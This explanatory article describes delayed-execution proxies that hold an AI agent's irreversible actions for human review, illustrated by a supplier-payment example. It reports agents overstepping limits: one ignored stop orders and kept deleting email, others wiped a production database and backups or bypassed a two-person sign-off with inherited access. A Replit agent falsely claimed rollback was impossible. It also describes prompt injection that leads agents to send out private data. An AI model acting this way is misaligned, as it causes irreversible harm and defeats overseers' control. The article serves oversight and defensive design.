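# Delaying an AI agent's irreversible actions so that a person can review and cancel them

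## What a delayed-execution proxy does

A delayed-execution proxy is software that sits between an AI agent and the services the agent uses, such as a mail server or a bank. When the agent requests an action that can't be fully reversed, the proxy shows the request to a person, waits for a set time, and then passes it on unless the person has cancelled it.

Definitions of an AI agent vary, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with some independence and acts toward a goal its user has set. Most current agents run on language models, which by themselves only produce text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as "send payment" with an account number and an amount. Ordinary software reads the request,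 runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. This loop doesn't require a pause, and the software can run a call in less time than a person needs to read it.

For some calls the speed is harmless, because someone can put things back. An irreversible action is one whose effects the party that took it cannot fully restore. A message that somebody has read is the simplest case. (Reversibility comes in degrees, but the plain cases are enough to show the mechanism.)

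### Why a stop command can come too late

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs Meta's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described losing control of an agent that was clearing out her email. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a messaging app. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent software condenses the older part of a long conversation so that the model can keep working, and her instruction was lost in the process.

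The screenshot Yue posted shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to repeat until all the old mail was gone. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. The deletions ended only when she killed all the processes on that machine, as she put it in a later message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

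Accounts agree that control of the agent failed, but they differ on the damage. Wang and colleagues report that more than 200 emails were irreversibly deleted. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete. Some of the mail may have been recoverable, because one visible command referred to trashing mail and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

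Both of Yue's safeguards were text in her conversation with the model. The rule about asking first disappeared when the software condensed that text, and her orders to stop went through the same channel. Wang and colleagues make the general point that nothing enforces a prohibition typed into a prompt, and the agent weighs it against other requests. A separate proxy program that held bulk deletions for, say, an hour would not have depended on what the model still had in its context. Yue could have cancelled the deletions from her phone, as long as her cancellation went to the proxy and not to the agent.

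Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another case, someone induced a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the firm logged the export only after the data had left. Of 695 incidents, they classed 60 as failures that people could see but had no real opportunity to stop in time, and 54 of those 60 involved agents working largely on their own. The incidents come from public databases, so the figures cover only reported incidents and can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

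### Announce, hold, execute or cancel, record

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and makes about 40 payments per working day. Last week an email arrived with new bank details for one supplier, and the agent updated the supplier's file. One of today's payments goes to the new account. The email may be genuine, or it may come from a thief posing as the supplier, in which case the company will probably not recover all of its money. The tool call for this payment has the same form as the calls for the day's other payments.

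At 10:00 the agent makes the call, which goes to the proxy. Only the proxy can instruct the bank. It first writes an announcement, a record that shows reviewers the exact action, its target, the reason for it and the time it will run. Here the announcement lists the €18,000 payment, the new account number, the invoice and the run time of 14:00 today. A useful announcement would also include the fact that the company has never paid this account before.

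A delay protects users only if someone is told about the pending action. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker gained access to a trading agent's dashboard and gave instructions to move funds. The instructions sat in a queue, which created a delay of sorts, but nobody saw them until 55.5 ether (a cryptocurrency), worth about $106,200, had left the wallet.

The proxy holds the payment from 10:00 to 14:00, and the bank meanwhile receives nothing. The agent gets a reply that the payment is pending and can move on to the next invoice. The hold works only if the agent has no other route to the bank. If the agent has its own login, or can borrow an employee's, it can make the payment without going through the proxy. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, for example, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to sign off on production changes. It took a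 cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

The proxy then executes the payment or cancels it. In this example, someone in accounts reads the announcement and phones the supplier on the old number. If the supplier has not changed banks, the reviewer cancels the payment and the proxy drops the request, so no money is sent. If the supplier confirms the change, the payment can go ahead. If nobody responds by 14:00, the proxy follows the default on expiry, the rule the company chose for holds that nobody answers. A well-designed proxy also runs a release check just before paying, to test whether the conditions that justified the payment at 10:00 are still true. For example, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand at noon.

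Last, the proxy records the request, the announcement, the answer and who gave it, and the bank's response. If nobody answers, it records that too. Otherwise the company cannot tell a payment that somebody checked from one that went through because the delay expired, or work out later how many bad payments its reviewers stop. The record has to begin with the request, because a log that starts at execution can only show bad payments that have already gone through.

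### Veto windows, approval gates, undo and off switches

A hold is a veto window if the action runs unless someone cancels it, and an approval gate if the action runs only after someone approves it. The two can look identical on a reviewer's screen until the hold's deadline. If a payment is held until 14:00 and nobody responds, it is sent under a veto window but remains on hold under an approval gate.

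An approval gate on every payment requires a reviewer to make 40 decisions a day, nearly all of them approvals. A veto window requires a response only when something is wrong, though somebody still has to read the announcements to find out. If the reviewer is absent, the gate delays all 40 payments, while the veto window lets the 39 legitimate ones go out on time but may also let the fraudulent one through.

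Undo comes after the effect. Once the €18,000 has gone, the company can ask its bank to try to recall it, and success then depends on the receiving bank and on what is left in the account. Often the best available remedy is compensation, a later action that offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state, such as a refund. Wang and colleagues point out that undo exists only where the original operation left intact whatever the reversal needs. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing the cache of a single project, deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Another agent, exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist and could not give the person's place back. A hold avoids this problem because there is nothing yet to reverse. (The "undo send" button in many email programs is, despite its name,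 a short veto window. The program waits some seconds before sending, and the button cancels.)

An off switch stops the whole agent. It is indispensable when an agent is misbehaving generally, and it was what finally worked for Yue. But it stops the 39 good payments along with the bad one, and it does not undo actions that have already taken effect. A bot at an Australian telecommunications firm kept dispatching field technicians in error while staff tried to shut it down, and stopping it did not bring back the crews it had already sent.

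If the company uses both controls, the switch that turns off the agent also has to freeze the proxy's queue. Otherwise, when the company switches off its payment agent at 11:00, the requests the agent made at 10:00 will still go out at 14:00 under a veto window.

### The 1978 scale

The timed veto is much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that work a computer might take over. It proposed ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the human. Most later authors quote a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, as *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) notes. In that version, the computer only offers options at levels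 2 to 4, and at levels 8 and 9 it has already acted and may or may not tell anyone. Levels 5 to 7 are the ones relevant to a hold.

| Level | Rule for the machine | The payment to the changed account | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Act if a person approves | Waits for a yes | The money stays |
| 6 | Give a person limited time to veto, then act | Leaves at 14:00 unless someone cancels | The money leaves at 14:00 |
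| 7 | Act, then always inform a person | Leaves at 10:00, and a notice follows | The money left at 10:00 |

Level 5 is an approval gate and level 6 is a veto window. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, call them "management by consent" and "management by exception", terms that are common in research on unmanned aircraft. At level 5, the machine tells the person about an action beforehand and needs an answer before it can act. At level 6, it still tells the person beforehand but can act without an answer. At level 7, it acts without an answer and tells the person afterwards. Since only the early notice separates level 6 from level 7, it is easy to build a level 6 system that is really level 7, for example by holding actions for only two seconds or sending the announcements to a mailbox that nobody opens.

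How much time a person needs depends partly on what else that person is doing. Mitchell and colleagues studied operators who each supervised four unmanned aircraft. They divided the time an aircraft waits for its operator into the time before the operator notices the problem, the time the problem waits behind other work, and the time the operator takes to deal with it. At level 5 these waits make the payment late, but at level 6, if they add up to more than the hold, the veto comes after the money has been sent.

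*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of authority that a supervisor can have over a subordinate, whether human or machine. Under approval authority, the subordinate cannot proceed until the supervisor accepts a plan. Under override authority, the subordinate proceeds until the supervisor steps in. The two may agree on a lag during which the subordinate must wait for a possible override, but Miller warns that the supervisor may still not act in time. In the OpenClaw case, Yue had asked for approval authority. After compaction, she could only try to override the agent with no lag, and her messages had no effect on it. A delayed-execution proxy supplies the lag and enforces it from outside the agent.

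How safe each level on the scale is depends partly on how long the action can wait, so the scale is not a ranking from safe to dangerous. An invoice can usually wait a few hours for review, but some actions cannot. Inagaki discusses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in which the pilots responded to a terrain warning at once but left the speed brake extended. He argues that a mechanism that retracted it automatically could have prevented the crash. A pause for a veto would have used up time the crew did not have.

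Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to the scale on other grounds. A single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other, but Shneiderman argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already applied the scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A delayed-execution proxy affects only the last stage. The supplier agent can read, match and schedule invoices without anyone watching, and the hold applies when money is about to move. Payments also don't all need the same level. The company could let payments to familiar accounts run at level 6 and keep the payment to the changed account at level 5, where it waits until someone has phoned the supplier.

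## Deciding which actions to hold

Payments are only a small part of what the supplier-payment agent does. It also opens emails, looks up orders, edits supplier records, files invoices and writes to suppliers. If the proxy held every call, it would delay work that needs no review and send the reviewer too many announcements. The company therefore has to decide which calls to hold, which it can do in four steps.

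1. Write down what the call will change, given its actual inputs, and who outside the company will see or receive something.
2. Ask whether the company could restore the earlier state exactly. If it couldn't, ask whether a later action could compensate at a cost known in advance. If the answer is no or nobody knows, treat the action as irreversible.
3. Estimate the harm if the action is wrong and nobody notices for a day.
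4. Let the action run if the company can recover cheaply and the harm is small. Otherwise hold it, and use an approval gate where the harm would be severe.

### Why severity needs its own step

An irreversible action can matter very little. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, which the company's model Claude scored for risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possibly substantial harm). Calls that sent meeting reminders, which can't be unsent, averaged 1.7. Calls that showed patients' medical records to users who requested them averaged 4.4, even though they didn't change the records.

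The changed bank details in the supplier example are the opposite case. The edit warrants a hold even though anyone in accounts can type the old number back in, because it determines where the next payments go, and those may be impossible to recover. With a hold, a reviewer would have seen the edit a week before the €18,000 was due to leave.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested software that blocks actions based only on how fully they can be reversed. For each tool, a person wrote down in advance which other tool reverses it and how completely. Before each call ran, the software searched for a sequence of steps to reverse it, scored the sequence from 0 to 1 based on its weakest step, and blocked the call if the score was below 0.80. The researchers ran six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms firm. Average task scores rose with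 blocking in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the retail tasks, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

One plausible reason is that customers often want irreversible actions, though the experiment didn't isolate this factor. Kang and colleagues say that their score measures recoverability, not safety or whether the user authorised the action. Task scores don't measure prevented harm either, so some of the refusals may have been worthwhile. Their software refused calls outright. A hold is less disruptive because it only delays legitimate actions.

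### Restore, compensate or neither

The distinction between restoring and compensating comes from database research. A 1987 design called the saga splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating step to run if a later one fails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to agents and sorts their actions into four types: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; reversible ones, which have an exact inverse; compensable ones, such as booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee; and irreversible ones, such as a settled payment.

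Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and attach a default policy to each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
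| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: disclosure, destruction without a copy, or another effect beyond recall or compensation | Never act autonomously |

A person can still explicitly authorise an R4 action, but a veto window that expires unanswered doesn't count as explicit authorisation. A strict reading of the policy therefore requires an approval gate for every R4 action.

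Most sorting mistakes will probably concern R1, because people tend to assume that an undo command is enough. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action. Whoever is responsible for the agent must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. Outside parties must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A payment log meets the first requirement because it shows exactly what left the account, but it doesn't let the company take the money back.

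Disclosure always fails the third requirement. Restoring the company's copy of a file from a backup doesn't affect what a recipient has read, saved or forwarded. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message. A company may lower the class of other actions if it records a reason, but not the class of a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notices, such as an automatic alert that a file has changed, and class those by the change itself. They concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

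Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) does the same for a mistaken notification. Whether a correction is enough depends on how the email does harm. If the email gives the wrong meeting time, a correction that arrives before the meeting repairs nearly everything, but if the supplier list is attached, the recipient still has it after any correction. A proxy can't reliably distinguish these cases from the form of the call, so it is safer to put outgoing messages in R4 and let the severity step release the trivial ones.

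### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They put 62.1% of the tools in R0, the label for tools that change nothing, and 21.5% in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything (115 of 203) are in R4.

The share of irreversible calls in actual use looks much smaller. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the calls it sampled appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and agents that make many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits, count for more in the sample. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or simulated. The share is likely to be far higher for an agent whose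 main job is to pay people and write to them.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft label for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. This isn't an independent check, since Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The disagreements are still useful because they varied by label. Sufi kept 30 of 34 tools in R4 and 28 of 34 in R0, but only one of 31 in R1. Sufi moved the other 30 up, often because an outsider might have seen the change or because someone else would have to carry out the recovery. A company that lets R1 actions run without a hold should therefore test the restoration before relying on the label.

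A tool's name is not enough to decide whether a particular call should be held. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich editor. Inputs also matter, because a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can call a function that writes it. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier starts from a tool's broadest effect and lowers the class only when the inputs match a narrow form that someone has declared harmless. It puts unknown calls in R4.

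### What tool annotations add

Many tools already carry machine-readable descriptions of their behaviour. MCP defines four yes-or-no hints for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. A tool with no hints counts as one that writes, may make destructive changes, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

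The hints are a reasonable way to start sorting actions, but none of them covers whether a call can be undone. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, even though it only adds something. Moving a file to a trash folder removes it from view but is easy to reverse. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, the result differed from their draft label for 118 of them. The hints marked ten tools as read-only that had a draft label of R4. No combination of hints translates to R2, because no hint covers compensation.

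The hints can also be false. A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore tells client software to distrust hints from untrusted servers and to rely on controls such as sandboxes and network rules for guarantees. A proxy may use a hint from an unknown server to raise an action's class but should never use one to lower it.

### Actions that become dangerous in sequence

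Some tool calls are harmful only after others. The MCP maintainers give the example of email search, whose risk depends on which other tools the agent has. If an agent can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out, a stranger can write text that instructs it to send out the private data.

To handle this, Waghmare and Sufi built a session guard, which records what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard classifies every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those Waghmare and Sufi could tie it to a particular action. The session guard would have referred that action to a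 person in all 29 runs. A simpler rule, which refers every call that writes and no call that reads, would have done so in 18, and a rule that refers only high-severity calls would have done so in nine.

The guard's whole gain over the read/write rule comes from not treating web page fetches as ordinary reads. A fetch can send stolen data to whoever runs the site, because the requested address can contain that data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetches as ordinary reads, the guard's result fell back to 18 of 29.

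The extra coverage added few prompts. On the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have triggered about 1.57 prompts per run, practically the same as the read/write rule. The high-severity rule would have triggered about 0.9. But 1.57 prompts per run is still a heavy load. A team that ran 100 such tasks a day would get about 157 prompts, enough to make reviewer fatigue a concern. Only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt.

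These figures come from replays of old recordings, all from one superseded model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No reviewer answered any of the prompts, so the figures cover which actions would have reached a person, but not how many bad ones that person would have stopped.

### When a snapshot can replace the hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building applications. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work.

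That was false, and Lemkin got the data back. A Replit spokesperson, in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, attributes the recovery to checkpoints, which are saved versions of the whole application that a user can restore. Replit's documentation already described the feature, as The Stack pointed out, but Lemkin had asked the agent. People who run agents should find out beforehand what they can restore, by reading the documentation and doing a trial restoration.

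A snapshot is often better than a hold where it works, because the action can run at once and nobody has to review it unless something goes wrong. The open-source add-on irredux, made for the coding agent Claude Code, copies the working files before the agent acts and asks the user only about actions that no copy could reverse. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) builds a similar snapshot step into the program that executes an agent's actions, so that the agent cannot skip it.

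Waghmare and Sufi let a snapshot lower an action to R1 only if the company states what it saves, how it will restore the copy and how long it will keep it, and the software confirms the copy before the action runs. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original class. A snapshot can restore only what it contains, so a copy of a private file doesn't help reverse a payment, a change of access rights or an automation triggered by the edit. In their replay, 15 of 59 calls that added text to a file qualified, and on attack-free runs snapshots removed one of 1,904 approval points. Snapshots probably help more with coding agents, which mostly edit files.

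The more people work on the same material, the more work restoring a snapshot can destroy. Suppose the agent rewrites a paragraph at 10:00 and a colleague adds another at 11:00. Restoring the 09:59 copy removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file, and a full restoration erased the later edit every time. A merge that compared the saved, current and agent-edited versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. Later work was also lost in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Replit's rollback has the same risk because it discards every change made after the checkpoint,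 including changes to the database.

Snapshots also fail when the action can also delete them. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 also deleted the backups because, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting company Railway kept them on the same storage volume as the live data. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that a person who deleted a volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, while the programming interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS could not have done so alone, so for PocketOS the deletion was at best R3.

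Railway (2026) has since added the same soft delete to its programming interface, which now hides deleted data but keeps it for 48 hours. Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy, arguing that only a change to the tools, not a better model or planner, can reduce the harm from an irreversible step already taken. Replit made a similar change in October 2025, when it began keeping certain deleted databases for seven days, but at launch users had to ask support to restore them (Replit, 2025). Under Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement, a deletion that only support can undo is R3, not R1, so a company that depended on this kind of recovery would still have reason to hold deletions.

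An agent framework probably won't provide a way to recover from an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that he prefers to have a fixed script, rather than the agent, make critical changes, partly because a script can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact steps to restore it.

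### Ten actions of the payment agent

The table applies the procedure to the supplier-payment agent. The classes are judgements based on Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, and another company could reasonably assign different classes.

| Action | Class | Harm if wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an invoice in the mailbox | R0 | None by itself | Run |
| Match an invoice to an order in the ledger | R1 | Small | Run and log |
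| Delete old invoices after a confirmed separate backup | R1 | Small while the backup lasts | Run and notify |
| Change a supplier's bank details | R1 until a payment uses them | Severe | Approval gate |
| Schedule a small payment that the bank will cancel for €5 until the day before | R2 until the cut-off | Small | Run and announce |
| Pay a familiar supplier €900 | R3 | Moderate | Veto window |
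| Give a contractor access to the ledger | R3 | Severe | Approval gate |
| Pay €18,000 to the changed account | R4 | Severe | Approval gate |
| Send a standard payment notice to the address on file | R4 | Trivial | Standing authorisation |
| Email the full supplier list to an outside accountant | R4 | Severe | Approval gate |

The two immediate payments have the same form but belong to different classes. If the €900 is a mistake, the company can ask the supplier to return it, and a supplier that wants more orders probably will. The company would have nobody to ask if a thief owned the changed account. For the scheduled payment, the bank's cancellation period already serves as a veto window, so the proxy only has to announce the payment and make sure someone can cancel it before the cut-off.

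Without the severity step, every R4 action would need approval, and if the agent sends one notice per payment, a person would have to make 40 decisions a day about notices alone. The company can instead authorise one exact template in advance, for addresses already on file, and have the proxy hold any message that doesn't match. A thief could then divert the notices by changing a supplier's email address on file, so that change needs the same approval as a change of bank details.

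## Building the announcement, the hold and the release

Once the company has decided which calls to hold, it needs a proxy that holds them reliably and people with defined roles. The proposer, which is the payment agent in the running example, requests the action. The reviewer reads the announcement and can approve the action. The canceller can stop the action at any time before release. The proxy acts as the executor.

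The same employee can review and cancel actions, but it makes sense to let more people cancel than approve. A mistaken cancellation usually delays the action by a day, whereas a mistaken approval could cost the company €18,000. The agent may withdraw its own request but must not be able to approve it. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires that the credentials an agent uses for access not be enough to approve a high-risk write.

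### The proxy keeps the credentials

The company has to keep the key to its bank account where the agent can't read it. Many services use bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) warn that a manipulated model can leak such a credential through a tool input, a log or even a paraphrase.

Their system puts a local program called a broker between the agent and its secrets. The agent first states what it wants to do. The broker checks this against its policy and returns a handle, a temporary permit limited to, say, one web address and one form of request. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks that it belongs to this session and hasn't expired or run out of uses, and that the request isn't a replay of an earlier one. It then checks the contents of the request, adds the credential and sends it. A delayed-execution proxy would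 hold the request just before adding the credential, and the handle's expiry time would have to allow for the wait.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a healthcare deployment. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts and configuration files that any user could read. The remedy was a second container that holds all the keys and forwards the agent's requests.

A vault that protects credentials does not delay an agent's actions. Without further rules, it would send the €18,000 payment as soon as the agent requested it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a vendor's test of its own credential vault, in which agent code completed an authenticated call without ever having the key. But every request to an outside service was read-only, and the vendor lists human approval among the remaining problems.

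CapSeal's broker runs on the agent's own machine and relies on attackers not having administrator rights there. *aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the rules, keys and secrets to a separate machine that the agent has no credentials to read or change, which is safer if the agent can run arbitrary commands. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists limiting an agent's privileges from outside the generative model as one of the compliance challenges specific to agents. Wherever the company keeps the credentials, the agent can bypass a hold if it has another route to the service.

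### Storing and fingerprinting the request

When the agent makes the call, the proxy saves the whole request: the function, every input, the agent's identity and the time. It later executes this saved copy, so the agent never has to resubmit the payment with inputs that may have changed. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system that handles approvals this way and requires them for 20 of its 85 tools. Its saved copy includes the records that the tool matched to the agent's words, and after approval the system resumes from that point.

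The proxy then puts the saved request into a standard format, so that "€18,000" and "€18000.00" are written the same way, and computes its fingerprint with a cryptographic hash. This function turns any data into a short string, and in practice changing even one digit produces a different string. The reviewer's approval includes the fingerprint. Just before release, the proxy computes the fingerprint again and sends the request only if it matches the approved one. If the action includes a file, the fingerprint has to cover the file's contents, because a file can change while its name stays the same.

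European payment law has a similar rule for electronic payments. Under the "dynamic linking" article of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. A code for €900 to one supplier therefore can't authorise €18,000 to another.

In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their system, EffectMatch, with and without such a link. EffectMatch shows the approver the same standardised content that it later signs and enforces. In one test, it checked a change that marked an invoice as paid, and the researchers then substituted one that marked it as cancelled. With the link, EffectMatch rejected the substitute in all 20 runs. Without it, the substitute went through in all 20, even though the system still checked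 signatures, expiry and single use.

### What the announcement has to show

The reviewer of the €18,000 payment needs enough information to decide without opening the agent's conversation. An announcement could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where the proxy gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay €18,000.00 once, from the main account | Saved request |
| Payee | Supplier's name and full account number | Saved request and supplier file |
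| Unusual facts | First payment to this account; bank details changed last week after an email | Payment history and change log |
| Reason | Payment of an invoice that matches an order, with links to both | Agent's explanation |
| Recovery | Unlikely once the money has left | Company's list of action classes |
| Timing | Requested at 10:00; hold ends at 14:00 | Proxy |
| If nobody answers | The payment does not go out | Rule for this kind of action |
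| What to do | Phone the supplier on the old number, then approve or cancel | Company's procedure |

The proxy should fill in most of these fields itself, because a thief may have deceived the agent. If the agent wrote the whole announcement, it might describe the new account as "the supplier's updated account", repeating what the thief's email said. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a check becomes self-attestation if the agent supplies the standard for judging its own action. The agent's reason is still useful, as long as the announcement labels it as the agent's.

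The announcement should also show which record matched the agent's description. Pan and Hou's tools accept a description such as "downtown branch", look for the matching record and show it in a preview before anything changes. For a payment, the match itself may be wrong, and a reviewer who sees only the supplier's name can't notice that the proxy is about to pay a different company with a similar name.

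Even a careful reviewer can't judge what the announcement leaves out. Zhang and colleagues prepared 38 pairs of operations. The two requests in each pair looked identical, but one operation would also cause a hidden, unapproved change. They gave the requests to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which let 8 through and blocked 30. Because the model couldn't tell the operations in a pair apart, its decisions would have let through 8 harmful operations and 8 clean ones, and blocked 30 of each.

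With some services, the proxy can show the result instead of the request. EffectMatch runs a database change inside an open transaction, lists everything that changed, and saves the change only if the list matches what the application approved. In a test on three public database tasks, it rejected all 27 runs in which researchers had planted extra, missing or altered changes. A rule that inspected only the text of the command accepted all 27.

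This method doesn't transfer directly to a long hold because EffectMatch locks the tables it is checking until it saves or discards the change. A four-hour lock would stop everyone else from using the company's ledger. A proxy could instead make the change, record the result, undo it at once and repeat it at release, saving only if the second result matches the announcement. The proxy can't test a bank payment this way, but it can build the payment instruction from the approved content and check the account afterwards. The announcement of a payment should also list any side effects the company knows about, such as an automatic message from the bank to the payee.

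The proxy must then send the announcement to a reviewer, and it should use a channel that the agent can't edit. The payment agent works in the company's mailbox, for example, so it could file an emailed announcement with the invoices before anyone had read it. The hold should begin when the messaging service accepts the announcement, not when the agent makes its request. That way, the reviewer still gets the full four hours if the service is down for an hour.

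### The timer and the states

The timer has to run outside the agent, because the agent's session may end, crash or lose part of its context during the hold. A simple method is to save the deadline with the request as a date and time and have a scheduler check for expired holds every few seconds. A countdown in the proxy's memory would disappear if the proxy restarted.

When the proxy restarts after an outage, it should extend the saved deadline of each open hold by the length of the outage. Otherwise, if the proxy failed at 13:00 and restarted at 14:30, the scheduler would immediately release every payment whose veto window was due to end at 14:00, although nobody could have cancelled those payments after 13:00.

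Each held action is in one state at a time, and the proxy accepts only these changes:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Canceller cancels, or the agent withdraws the request | Cancelled |
| Held | Reviewer approves | Releasing |
| Held | Deadline passes under a veto window | Releasing |
| Held | Deadline passes under an approval gate | Held or Cancelled, depending on the default on expiry |
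| Releasing | Release check fails | Cancelled |
| Releasing | Bank confirms the payment | Executed |
| Releasing | Bank refuses the payment | Failed |
| Releasing | No reply arrives | Unknown |
| Unknown | Someone establishes what happened | Executed or Failed |

The Cancelled, Executed and Failed states are final. If the company wants to pay after a cancellation, the agent has to make a new request, which gets its own announcement and hold.

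At the end of a veto window, a canceller may click at 13:59:59, just as the scheduler is about to release a €900 payment. If both read the state as Held and then act, the canceller sees a confirmation but the payment still goes out. The database can prevent this by changing the state to Releasing or Cancelled only if it is still Held, with the check and the change made in one indivisible step. The first request to arrive then succeeds, and the other fails.

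The screen should report a cancellation only after the database has saved it. Someone who clicks too late needs to know immediately, because a quick call to the bank may still help. OpenPort recommends a fixed error code for attempts to act on a request that is already final.

### Releasing an action only once

A bank may carry out an instruction but its reply may get lost. The proxy cannot distinguish this from an instruction that never arrived. If the proxy sends the instruction again, the supplier may receive €900 twice.

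The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. If the proxy computes this key at each attempt, a held payment retried in the next interval gets a new key and looks like a new payment. Two genuine payments of €900 in the same interval could get the same key, so the bank would ignore the second. The proxy can avoid both problems by giving each hold one random identifier when it saves the request and using that as the key for every attempt.

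The proxy also has to recognise when the agent submits the same request twice. Pan and Hou's system does this by comparing selected inputs, but by default it looks back only 24 hours. If a hold starts on Friday and the agent repeats the request on Monday, the system treats the second request as new. A safer proxy would compare each new request with every open hold and warn the reviewer about likely duplicates.

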